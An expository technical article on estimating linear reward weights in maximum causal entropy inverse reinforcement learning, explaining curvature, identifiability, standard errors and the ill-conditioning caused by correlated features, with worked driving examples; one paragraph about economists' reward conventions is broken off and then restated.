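# Ill-conditioned reward weight estimates from correlated features and finite demonstrations

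## How reward weights are estimated from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from a record of what it did. It represents what the agent wants as a reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that scores well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including helicopter aerobatics, taxi route prediction and robots that steer around pedestrians.

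A common simplification treats the reward as a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen quantities, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, so the reward weights describe what the agent wants. Even when each weight has a single correct value, its estimate from a realistic amount of data can be badly wrong if two of the quantities rise and fall together in the recorded behaviour, or if one of them hardly varies. Statisticians call such an estimate ill-conditioned, meaning that small chance variations in the data cause large errors in the estimate.

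### From driving to a weighted sum

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. In Arora and Doshi's example, a car is joining a congested motorway. The state is the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, the actions are degrees of braking and accelerating, and the transition rule covers the physics and what the other drivers do. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of a policy, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the expert, meaning whoever's preferences are being estimated.

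A feature φ is a known numerical function of state and action. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses, among others, speed relative to the speed limit, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as discomfort) and the smallest distance to another car over the next second. With three such features the reward for one step is

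r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + θ₃φ₃(s, a),

where the weights θ are the unknowns. Adding up each feature along a trajectory τ gives the feature return φ(τ), and because the reward is linear, the whole trajectory earns θ·φ(τ). The feature expectation of a policy is its average feature return. Two policies with the same feature expectation earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights happen to be.

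### An expert who sometimes errs

Real drivers do not take the best action every time. A model in which they did would have to throw out every sensible set of weights after a single slip. The usual remedy is to suppose that the expert maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

θ·φ(π) + βH(π).

Here φ(π) is the feature expectation of policy π, β is the temperature, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for one that picks each action with equal probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy bonus makes it possible to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

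The policy that maximizes this sum is a softmax: in state s it takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Here Q(s, a) is the reward for this step plus the expected value of V at the next state, and V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β) is a smoothed maximum of Q(s, a) over the actions. Both can be computed by working backwards from the last step. If the outcome of every action is deterministic, the probability of a whole trajectory τ is proportional to exp(θ·φ(τ)/β).

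For example, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry might have four options for the next ten seconds. The invented reward weights are 2 on speed, −1 on jerk and 1 on distance to other cars. The last three columns give each option's softmax probability at three temperatures.

| Manoeuvre | Speed | Jerk | Distance | Total reward | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop back | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 3% | 21% |
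| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 24% | 26% |
| Overtake smoothly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 64% | 29% |
| Overtake abruptly | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 9% | 24% |

When the temperature β is near zero, the driver almost always overtakes smoothly. At β = 10, the driver chooses almost uniformly at random among four options, and the weights have little effect on the behaviour.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced this model to machine learning, but derived it differently. Among all the distributions over paths whose average features equal the observed ones, it picks the one with the highest entropy, since that distribution assumes nothing the data do not require. The result is the exponential rule above with β = 1. The researchers used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, divided into about 13,000 trips and described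 with 22 road features. On held-out trips, the fitted model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route. The 2008 method handled chance outcomes only approximately. This section describes Ziebart's 2010 causal-entropy version, which counts only the randomness in the actions.

### The loss and its gradient

Suppose there are n demonstrations, and let φ̂ be their average feature return. Fitting the weights means minimizing

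L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·φ̂,

where J*(θ) is the best attainable value of the regularized objective, that is, the largest θ·φ(π) + βH(π) over all policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, read it as a search for the weights under which the demonstrations look least suboptimal. The experts' own entropy bonus is missing from the second term, but it does not depend on θ and so has no effect on the answer.

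The gradient takes one observation. J* is a maximum over policies, and for any fixed policy the objective changes with θ at the rate φ(π). At the best policy, a small adjustment of the policy gains nothing to first order, so that direct rate is all that remains. Hence

∇L(θ) = φ(π_θ) − φ̂,

with π_θ the softmax policy for weights θ. The gradient is the model's feature expectation minus the demonstrators' average, and it vanishes exactly when the two match. Gleave and Toyer reach the same formula by treating the weights as Lagrange multipliers, in effect prices on the requirement that the features match. The loss is also convex, because a maximum of functions that are linear in θ is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

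In the lorry example with β = 1, the modelled driver has feature expectations of 1.52 for speed, 1.76 for jerk and 1.21 for distance. If a real driver drops back in 4 of 50 recordings, stays behind in 15, overtakes smoothly in 28 and overtakes abruptly in 3, the recorded averages are 1.22, 1.50 and 1.40. The gradient is the difference, (0.30, 0.26, −0.19), which means the modelled driver goes faster, jerks the car more and leaves less room than the real one. A step downhill lowers the weight on speed, makes the weight on jerk more negative and raises the weight on distance. One then recomputes the softmax policy and repeats the comparison until the modelled expectations match the recorded averages.

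The demonstrations enter this procedure only through φ̂, which contains one average per feature, however many demonstrations there are. The sampling error in the weights therefore comes entirely from sampling error in those averages. How much the fitting magnifies that error depends on the curvature of the loss.

### Maximum likelihood and least squares

A more natural statistical approach is to choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. In the lorry example, this gives the same weights. At the starting weights, the loss and the average negative log-probability of the 50 recorded choices are both 1.10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two are equal, up to the factor β, whenever the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

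With random dynamics, feature matching and maximum likelihood still agree given unlimited data, but they differ on any finite sample. Suppose a traffic light happened to be green on most of the recorded days. Then φ̂ contains more speed than the driver's policy would produce on average, and matching φ̂ attributes the excess to a preference for speed. The likelihood is conditional on the lights that occurred and scores only the driver's responses, so it does not attribute the excess to the driver's preferences. However, maximizing the likelihood is no longer a convex problem in general. Surveys tend to omit the distinction between the two criteria. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the feature-matching gradient as the gradient of the likelihood without stating that the dynamics must be deterministic.

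Ordinary least squares is the familiar case to hold all this against. There one observes n outcomes y = Xθ + noise, where each row of X holds the features of one observation and the noise is independent with variance σ². The estimate is θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and its covariance matrix is

σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹,

with the variances of the individual weights along the diagonal. The outcomes themselves do not appear in it. For a single feature x that averages zero, the formula reduces to σ² divided by n times the variance of x, so less noise, more observations or a feature that varies more widely all tighten the estimate. With several features, the inverse also depends on how they move together. Inverse reinforcement learning has no y, since nobody records the reward. Its information comes from choices, and the curvature of the loss takes the place of XᵀX.

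### The same model in economics, and the question of scale

Economists had been estimating this model, which they call dynamic discrete choice, for about two decades when Ziebart and colleagues published. John Rust's 1987 work is the usual starting point. In the economists' version, the driver always takes the best option, but each option carries a bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see. If these terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow a softmax from the observer's perspective. Kang (2026) proves this equivalence in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* and points out that no record of states and actions could distinguish the two models. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that Rust's estimation method and maximum causal entropy inverse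 reinforcement learning coincide when the reward is linear.

In economics, the spread of the hidden terms plays the role of β and raises the same difficulty, because only the ratio θ/β affects behaviour. Doubling the lorry driver's weights to 4, −2 and 2 and the temperature to 2 leaves the β = 1 column of the table unchanged. The analyst therefore can't tell a driver with strong preferences and a high temperature from one with mild preferences and a low temperature, and has to fix the scale by convention, either by setting β = 1 or by fixing one weight. Ziebart and colleagues expressed their taxi drivers' costs in seconds, with motorway driving fixed at 65 miles per hour, and on that scale each extra road segment added 1.4 seconds.

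Economists who do not restrict the reward to a few features need a convention for its level too. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a 2025 paper, suggests *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025)

(The paragraph above broke off mid-sentence; it should read as follows, and the section continues from there.)

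Economists who do not restrict the reward to a few features need a convention for its level too. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that it can be reasonable to assign zero reward to an outside option, such as buying nothing.

The scale of the weights matters when comparing two people. If one driver's weights are all twice another's, the first may care more or may be more consistent, and we cannot tell which from the data. Ratios of weights within one person are safer to interpret. The lorry driver, with weights of 2 on speed and 1 on distance, would give up two units of distance for one of speed, though this ratio still depends on the units in which the analyst measured each feature.

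### Why anyone wants the weights

One reason to estimate reward weights is to learn what someone values. Kang mentions health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted separate weights to individual motorway drivers. They preferred a linear reward to a neural network because the linear reward's weights have a physical meaning.

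The other reason to estimate reward weights is to predict behaviour in an environment that the demonstrations do not cover. A preference for short, quiet roads still applies on a new road network, where a policy learned on the old one is of little use. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom varied the rate. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to compute what owners would do under other taxes, so the accuracy of the predictions depends on those estimates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

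Errors in the weights can matter less when the goal is only to imitate the expert in the same environment. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectation earns the same reward as the expert under the true weights, even if the fitted weights are wrong. Such errors can also matter less when predicting behaviour in familiar situations. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits a planner's weights to the three-second manoeuvres that human drivers chose. The fitted weights reach a log-likelihood of −3.346, against −4.774 for chance. Setting all the weights equal, without any fitting, gives −3.786, which is about 70% of the improvement from chance to the best fit.

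## Identifiable weights and well-determined weights

Sampling error in the recorded feature averages causes larger errors in the estimated weights when behaviour responds weakly to changes in those weights. If a change to the weights leaves behaviour unchanged, no amount of data can show whether the true weights include that change. If it alters behaviour slightly, enough data will show whether they do, but this may take thousands of demonstrations.

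Weights are identifiable if no two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, call this structural identifiability. They use "practical identifiability" for the case where finite, noisy data give estimates precise enough for the purpose at hand. *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016) requires only a bounded confidence region for practical identifiability, so an estimate of 1 ± 1,000 would qualify even though it would be useless for most purposes.

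One can check both properties using the curvature matrix H(θ) = ∇²L(θ), the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (not the entropy H(π)). For k weights, H has k perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A zero eigenvalue marks an unidentifiable direction, and a small positive one marks a weak direction. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The demonstrations enter the loss only through a linear term, which has no curvature, so one can compute H for any assumed weights before recording any demonstrations.

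### The curvature of a single choice

The gradient of the loss is φ(π_θ) − φ̂, so H is the rate at which the modelled feature expectation moves as the weights change. For a single choice among several actions, the softmax gives action a the probability p(a), proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)/β). Differentiating this gives

∂p(a)/∂θ = p(a)(φ(a) − φ̄)/β,

where φ̄ is the average feature vector under p. An action becomes more likely when the weights move towards whatever it has more of than average. Multiplying by φ(a) and adding up over the actions gives

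H = Cov(φ)/β,

the covariance matrix of the features under the driver's own choice probabilities, divided by the temperature.

For the lorry driver at β = 1, the matrix is as follows.

| | Speed | Jerk | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.09 | 1.19 | −0.65 |
| Jerk | 1.19 | 1.70 | −0.75 |
| Distance | −0.65 | −0.75 | 0.41 |

Its eigenvalues are 3.00, 0.19 and 0.012, so the condition number is about 250. The weak direction is (0.46, 0.07, 0.89), which mainly raises the weights on speed and distance together, distance about twice as much. That combination of features comes to 1.77 for staying behind, 1.94 for overtaking smoothly and 1.73 for overtaking abruptly, so rewarding it more hardly affects the choice among these three. Only dropping back differs much, at 2.28, and the driver does that 3% of the time.

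In the next table, the weights move by the same distance, 1.29, first along the weak direction and then along the direction with the largest eigenvalue.

| | Weights (speed, jerk, distance) | Drop back | Stay behind | Overtake smoothly | Overtake abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2, −1, 1 | 3% | 24% | 64% | 9% |
| Weak direction | 2.59, −0.91, 2.14 | 5% | 20% | 68% | 7% |
| Strongest direction | 2.74, −0.05, 0.54 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 88% |

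In the second row, the driver cares more than twice as much about distance but behaves almost as before. In the third row, the driver changes from careful to reckless.

### The rank test

For a single choice, a direction v has zero curvature exactly when v·φ(a) is the same for every action. The test for this subtracts a reference action's features from those of every other action and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix X. *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for the EconIRL estimation package, gives the proof. If X has full column rank, the reward differences between actions determine θ. If it does not, some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, so θ and θ + v imply identical reward differences. For the lorry driver, with staying behind as the reference, the rows are (−1, 1, 1), (2, 2, −1) and (3, 5, −2). The determinant is 4, so the three weights are identifiable,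 but the test does not detect the condition number of 250.

A feature that takes the same value for every action fails the test. Traffic density at the moment of choice is an example, since its column in X is all zeros. A set of features can also fail, even if each of them varies. For example, the shares of the next ten seconds that the car spends in the left, middle and right lanes always add up to one, so raising all three weights by the same amount doesn't change the differences in reward between actions.

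### Several steps and feature advantages

Over a longer drive, braking now also affects speeds and distances for the next minute, so we have to compare actions over the whole remaining trajectory rather than by their immediate features alone. The feature advantage A(s, a) is the expected total of each feature from state s to the end of the drive if the driver takes action a now and follows the usual policy afterwards, minus the expected total before we know which action the driver will take.

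Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 75% of days and a back road on the rest. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes on 90% of days and 60 minutes on the other 10%, when there is an accident, so it averages 24 minutes. The expected journey is 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 30 = 25.5 minutes, so the feature advantage for minutes is −1.5 for the motorway and +4.5 for the back road. The motorway's feature advantage is still −1.5 on the day of an accident, because it measures the effect of the choice on the expected time and excludes chance events after the choice.

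Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the curvature from these advantages. Changing the weights in direction v changes Q(s, a) at the rate v times the expected future features after a, and changes V(s) at the average of those rates. Since log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β, this log-probability changes at the rate v·A(s, a)/β. Let Z(τ) be the sum of the feature advantages along a trajectory τ. The transition probabilities do not depend on the weights, so the log-probability of the trajectory changes at the rate v·Z(τ)/β. The derivative of the feature expectation is therefore the average of φ(τ)Z(τ)ᵀ/β.

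The feature return of a trajectory then splits into

φ(τ) = φ(π_θ) + Z(τ) + M(τ),

where M(τ) is the contribution of chance in the starting state and the transitions. Z averages zero and is uncorrelated with M, so only Z survives in the average:

H(θ) = E[Z(τ)Z(τ)ᵀ]/β.

Advantages at different steps are also uncorrelated, so H is a sum of one contribution per step. If transitions are deterministic and every trajectory starts in the same state, M is zero and H is again the covariance of the feature returns divided by β.

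The rank test also works with feature advantages in place of immediate differences, and many features that describe only the state then become informative. For example, if no action immediately changes the distance to the car in front, immediate differences in that distance cannot explain a driver's choice, but feature advantages can because braking affects the distance a few seconds later. EconIRL's version of the test does not cover this case directly because it starts from reward differences that an earlier step has already recovered. Some features vary from step to step but still have unidentifiable weights because their long-run totals are fixed. If every recorded journey has the same start and destination, total net progress towards the destination is always the same, so any bonus for progress now is exactly offset by having less progress left to make.

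### Zero curvature does not depend on the weights

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the reward is linear, the set of zero-curvature directions is the same for every θ, even though H(θ) varies with θ. A direction that is identifiable for one driver is therefore identifiable for all of them. If v·A(s, a) is zero for every action in every reachable state, adding v to the weights changes Q(s, a) by the same amount for all the actions in a state, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The reachable states are also the same for all drivers, because a softmax driver takes every action with positive probability whatever the weights.

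One check is therefore enough, and it can use any weights. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set all the weights to zero, which makes the policy uniformly random, and compute the zero-curvature directions from that policy. They then remove those directions from the loss. Otherwise, chance events in the recorded transitions could push the estimate along a direction that the expert's behaviour does not constrain.

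This result depends heavily on linearity. *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016) notes that a zero eigenvalue in the matrix of second derivatives does not in general imply unidentifiability. For example, θ⁴ has zero curvature at its only minimum, θ = 0. Nonlinear models can also have isolated alternative solutions, as in Preston and colleagues' example of a sum of two decaying exponentials, where swapping the two decay rates changes nothing. The convex loss of a linear reward rules out such isolated alternatives, so if H has no zero eigenvalue, the best-fitting weights are unique.

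### From curvature to standard errors

Let θ* be the weights that fitting would give with unlimited data, and θ̂ the estimate from n demonstrations. The modelled feature expectation equals the expert's true one at θ* and the recorded average φ̂ at θ̂. For small errors, the difference between these two expectations is roughly H(θ̂ − θ*). Hence

θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹(φ̂ − φ_E),

with φ_E the expert's true feature expectation. If G is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature return from one trajectory to the next, φ̂ has covariance G/n, and the estimated weights have covariance

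H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n.

This is the classical large-sample result, and it holds even if no weights reproduce the expert exactly, in which case θ* is the best available fit. If the model is well-specified, the transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, then G = βH and the formula shrinks to

βH⁻¹/n.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the variance of the estimate is β/(nλ). Halving the curvature λ therefore reduces accuracy in that direction as much as discarding half the demonstrations.

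With 50 recordings of the lorry driver, the standard error, meaning the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.08 along the strongest direction and 1.29 along the weakest. The step along the weak direction in the table above was one standard error long. For the separate weights the formula gives

| | True weight | Standard error, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 0.63 |
| Jerk | −1 | 0.25 |
| Distance | 1 | 1.15 |

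Fifty recordings are too few to show whether this driver likes or dislikes keeping a distance. Reducing the standard error of that weight to 0.1 would take about 6,600. Yet fifty are already enough to estimate the combination of weights along the strongest direction accurately. Preston and colleagues point out that, in general, a particular combination of parameters can be well determined when the individual parameters are not, so it helps to decide early which quantity one needs.

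The formula is an approximation for large n, and 50 is not very large here. The driver has a one-in-five chance of never dropping back in 50 recordings. If that happens, the fit drives the probability of dropping back towards zero by sending the distance weight towards minus infinity. Determining how many demonstrations make the approximation reliable requires finite-sample theorems.

### Two differences from regression

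The expression βH⁻¹/n looks like the least-squares formula σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, with β in place of the noise variance and nH in place of XᵀX. In regression the analyst knows X from the start, but here the feature values depend on the driver's choices, which in turn depend on the weights being estimated. Preston and colleagues describe the same complication for nonlinear models generally, where the matrix corresponding to X varies with the true parameters.

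Temperature alone can have a large effect on the standard error. With the lorry driver's weights and n = 50 held fixed, the standard error of the distance weight is 1.15 times the weight itself at β = 1, about 9 times at β = 10 and over 14 times at β = 0.25. It grows in both directions because near-random and near-constant choices both provide little information about the weights.

In practice, one has to evaluate H at the estimated weights, which may not be close enough to the true ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the weights are off by a vector of length ℓ, the curvature in any direction is off by a factor of at most exp(Bℓ/β), where B is a bound on the length of Z(τ). For the lorry driver, B is about 6.4, so an error of length 0.1 distorts the curvature by a factor of at most 1.9, which is tolerable. For an error of length 1, the bound is a factor of about 600, which is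 too loose to be useful, so standard errors computed from a bad estimate may also be inaccurate.

In regression, any variation in a feature also helps determine its weight, but in inverse reinforcement learning only variation that comes from the expert's choices does. For a well-specified model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split G into βH, which comes from the actions, and a second matrix, which comes from the randomness of the environment. The second matrix adds to the noise in φ̂ but contributes nothing to H.

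In the commuter example, noise from accidents multiplies the number of days feature matching needs for a given accuracy by 17. With β = 1, choosing the motorway 75% of the time implies a weight of −0.18 per minute. The curvature is the average squared feature advantage, 0.75 × 1.5² + 0.25 × 4.5² = 6.75. The variance of the journey time is 114.75, of which 6.75 comes from the choice of road and 108 from accidents. After 100 days, feature matching estimates the weight with a standard error of 0.16, nearly as large as the weight. Without the noise from accidents, the standard error would be 0.04.

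Maximum likelihood, which scores only the choice of road, avoids this penalty, and its covariance is βH⁻¹/n even with random transitions. But the likelihood problem is not convex in general, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable when transitions are random. If only the starting states are random, their algebra shows that computing the model's expectations from the recorded starting states, instead of the full distribution of starts, makes feature matching coincide with maximum likelihood again and keeps the problem convex.

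### An eigenvalue of one in a million

Suppose H has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ and there are 50 demonstrations, with β = 1 and deterministic transitions. The weights are identifiable by the definition above, but the standard error in the weak direction is 1/√(50 × 10⁻⁶), or about 141. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 million demonstrations. If the weights are around 1, 50 demonstrations are too few to give a useful estimate in this direction.

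The distinction still affects what to do next. A zero eigenvalue depends on the features and the environment, so recording a different driver on the same roads will not help. One has to change the features, fix a weight by convention or observe behaviour in another environment. A tiny positive eigenvalue also depends on the policy, so data from a driver with other habits might well allow a more precise estimate of the weight.

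An unidentifiable direction can be hard to tell numerically from one that is only poorly determined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small perturbations. When the transition probabilities are estimated from data, an unidentifiable direction can come out with a small positive value. For rewards observed in two environments, they replace the rank condition with a requirement that the smallest singular value (the counterpart of an eigenvalue for a matrix that is not square) that theory does not force to be zero exceed a multiple of the error in the transition matrices. With four actions and future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the multiple is about 2.5. A computed value of 10⁻⁶ then passes only if the transition matrices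 are accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which estimates from data rarely are. Where possible, it is safer to derive the zero-curvature directions algebraically, as with the lane shares that add up to one.

A small eigenvalue and a large standard error may also result only from the choice of units. Suppose the weak direction is a single feature, distance, that varies by about a metre in the demonstrations, and that the analyst recorded it in kilometres. Its variance is then 10⁻⁶ square kilometres. A driver whose weight is 1 per metre has a weight of 1,000 per kilometre, so a standard error of 141 is an error of 14%. In metres, the eigenvalue would be 1 and the standard error 0.14, which is the same relative error.

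### Condition numbers and units

Changing a feature's unit multiplies the feature by some constant c and divides its weight by c. The matching row and column of H are each multiplied by c, which changes the eigenvalues but not the information in the recordings. For the lorry driver, measuring distance in a unit a hundred times smaller raises the condition number from about 250 to about 80,000. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation lowers it to about 130.

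White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, point out that a suitable change of parameters can give the eigenvalues any positive values. For example, one could combine speed, jerk and distance into three new features for which H is the identity matrix and the condition number is 1. But the weights on these combinations have no clear meaning, and converting them back to weights on the original features restores the uncertainty.

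Even in sensible units, the condition number does not measure accuracy, because it compares eigenvalues and does not account for n. White and colleagues discuss a model of cell signalling with 48 unknown parameters. The original 63 data points left each parameter uncertain by a factor of between 50 and a million, although the model correctly predicted the results of new experiments. Another group used simulations to choose five further experiments that should determine every parameter to within 10%. The eigenvalues would still span many orders of magnitude, but the smallest would be large enough for this accuracy. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) also distinguishes sloppiness from identifiability. It calls a model sloppy if the largest eigenvalue is more than about 1,000 times the smallest, after taking logarithms of the parameters to remove their units. This generally can't be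 done for reward weights, because they can be negative.

A zero eigenvalue stays zero when the units change, because rescaling features cannot create or destroy an unidentifiable direction. The ratio of a weight's standard error to the weight also stays the same. In the smaller unit, the lorry driver's distance weight is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.0115, so the ratio is still 1.15. If the true weight is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and is no longer helpful. In that case, multiplying the standard error by the difference in the feature between two options and dividing by β gives the effect of a typical error in that weight alone on the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. Staying behind and overtaking smoothly differ by one of the original units of distance, so the effect is 1.15, or a factor of about three in the odds.

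## Features that rise and fall together

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes any small eigenvalues that come only from the choice of units. Any that remain come from correlation. Reward features are near-collinear if one of them is almost a linear combination of the others in the behaviour considered. Some weighted combination of the summed feature advantages Z(τ) then stays close to zero on nearly every trajectory, so a change to the reward weights in the same proportions is a weak direction.

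### Correlation among the expert's options

H is built from feature advantages, so it depends on how features vary together among the options open to the expert, which can differ greatly from how they vary together overall. Trips across a city involve more kilometres and more traffic lights than trips around the corner, so the two totals are strongly correlated over a month of driving. But feature advantages compare only the routes available for the same trip. If the shorter route sometimes has more lights and sometimes fewer, the weights on distance and traffic lights are easy to tell apart despite the correlation between the totals.

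The environment can also make features correlated that are unrelated elsewhere. Suppose a city has equal numbers of short busy roads, short quiet ones, long busy ones and long quiet ones, so that length and traffic are uncorrelated across the city. One commuter, however, always chooses between a short busy road and a quiet one that is 5 kilometres longer and has 500 fewer cars. If this commuter disliked each kilometre by 1 more and each car by 0.01 more, the two changes would cancel and the choices would stay the same. The recordings therefore show how the commuter trades distance against traffic, but not how much either matters. If the difference in traffic varies a little from day to day, the weights become identifiable, but the data still only weakly constrain this joint change in the two weights.

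Correlation also depends on the driver. For the careful lorry driver of the earlier sections, speed and jerk have a correlation of 0.87. For the reckless version, who nearly always overtakes abruptly, the correlation is 0.99, although both choose from the same four manoeuvres. If a driver uses only two manoeuvres, any two features that differ between those manoeuvres have a correlation of 1 or −1.

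### Acceleration and jerk

Some features are nearly collinear because their definitions are almost alike. Jerk, for example, is computed from acceleration, yet some driving rewards include both. Huang and colleagues include longitudinal acceleration and longitudinal jerk among their comfort features. *Driving with Style* (2019) uses a linear reward with 12 features, and acceleration and jerk are among the seven that describe the car's motion. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* uses mean squared jerk as its jerk feature.

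Total squared acceleration and total squared jerk can be almost proportional when a driver brakes smoothly. If deceleration follows A sin(πt/T) over a stop of T seconds, squared acceleration integrates to A²T/2 and squared jerk to (π/T)² times as much. For a driver who always brakes for four seconds, the ratio of squared jerk to squared acceleration is therefore 0.62, however hard the braking. If the duration varies from 3.8 to 4.2 seconds, the ratio only falls from 0.68 to 0.56. To separate the weights on the two features, the driver would have to mix short, sharp braking with long, gentle braking.

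Huang and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the data set, as does the 2020 sampling-based study. This puts the features on a common scale but leaves their correlations unchanged.

### Two features correlated at 0.99

Suppose a driver's reward contains only acceleration and jerk, with true weights of −1 and −0.5, so the driver dislikes both. The temperature is 1, the dynamics are deterministic, every drive starts in the same state and the model is well-specified. Each feature return has a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and there are 100 demonstrations. The curvature matrix is then the correlation matrix:

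| | Acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1 | 0.99 |
| Jerk | 0.99 | 1 |

The eigenvalue is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 for changes that move both weights by the same amount, and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for changes that raise one weight and lower the other equally. The condition number is the ratio of these eigenvalues, 199.

The covariance of the estimated weights is βH⁻¹/n. Both diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 50.25, the variance inflation factor; they would be 1 if the features were uncorrelated. Each weight therefore has a variance of 50.25/100 and a standard error of 0.71.

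| | True value | Standard error, correlation 0.99 | Standard error, uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on acceleration | −1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Weight on jerk | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Sum of the weights | −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Acceleration weight minus jerk weight | −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The correlation makes the estimate of the sum slightly more accurate. One hundred demonstrations are plenty to show how much this driver dislikes harsh driving overall, but they give almost no information about how that dislike divides between acceleration and jerk.

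Reducing each weight's standard error to 0.10 takes about 5,000 demonstrations. By comparison, the Pittsburgh taxi drivers studied by Ziebart and colleagues made about 520 recorded trips each. The number of demonstrations needed rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1. It is 5 times the uncorrelated number at a correlation of 0.9, 50 times at 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999.

### Wrong signs and wrong rankings

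Each of the two recorded feature averages has a standard error of 0.10, but the difference between them has a standard error of only 0.014 because acceleration and jerk rise and fall together. The fit relies on that small difference to separate the weights. The next table shows how errors in the averages change the estimates, assuming constant curvature.

| Error in the recorded averages | Acceleration weight | Jerk weight |
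|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both 0.10 too high | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Acceleration 0.01 too high, jerk 0.01 too low | 0 | −1.5 |
| Acceleration 0.01 too low, jerk 0.01 too high | −2 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the driver appears to enjoy jerk. This error is 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which is not unusual. The false weights fit the demonstrations nearly as well as the true ones, with an average log-probability per demonstration only about 0.01 lower.

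Over many data sets of 100 demonstrations, the estimated jerk weight has the wrong sign (positive) 24% of the time and the estimated acceleration weight 8%. The data determine their sum too precisely for both to be positive at once, so 32% of data sets give at least one wrong sign. The ranking is wrong more often, with jerk appearing to matter more than acceleration in 36% of data sets. With uncorrelated features, the ranking would be wrong in about one in 5,000 data sets, and a wrong sign would be even rarer.

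The same thing happens in ordinary regression. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame give an example with two predictors whose correlation is 0.95. Their correlations with the outcome are nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.25, but their standardized coefficients are 0.03 and 0.23.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, examined larger cases, including a data set of 21,263 superconducting materials. Its 81 features mostly summarize eight physical properties, each in ten similar ways. The fitted weights varied widely between samples and often had opposite signs on features with nearly the same physical meaning. Sharma and colleagues trace both problems to the small eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. They add that the opposite signs can appear even when the model predicts new data well and shows no overfitting. Good predictions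 on held-out drives are therefore weak evidence that a driver's individual weights are right.

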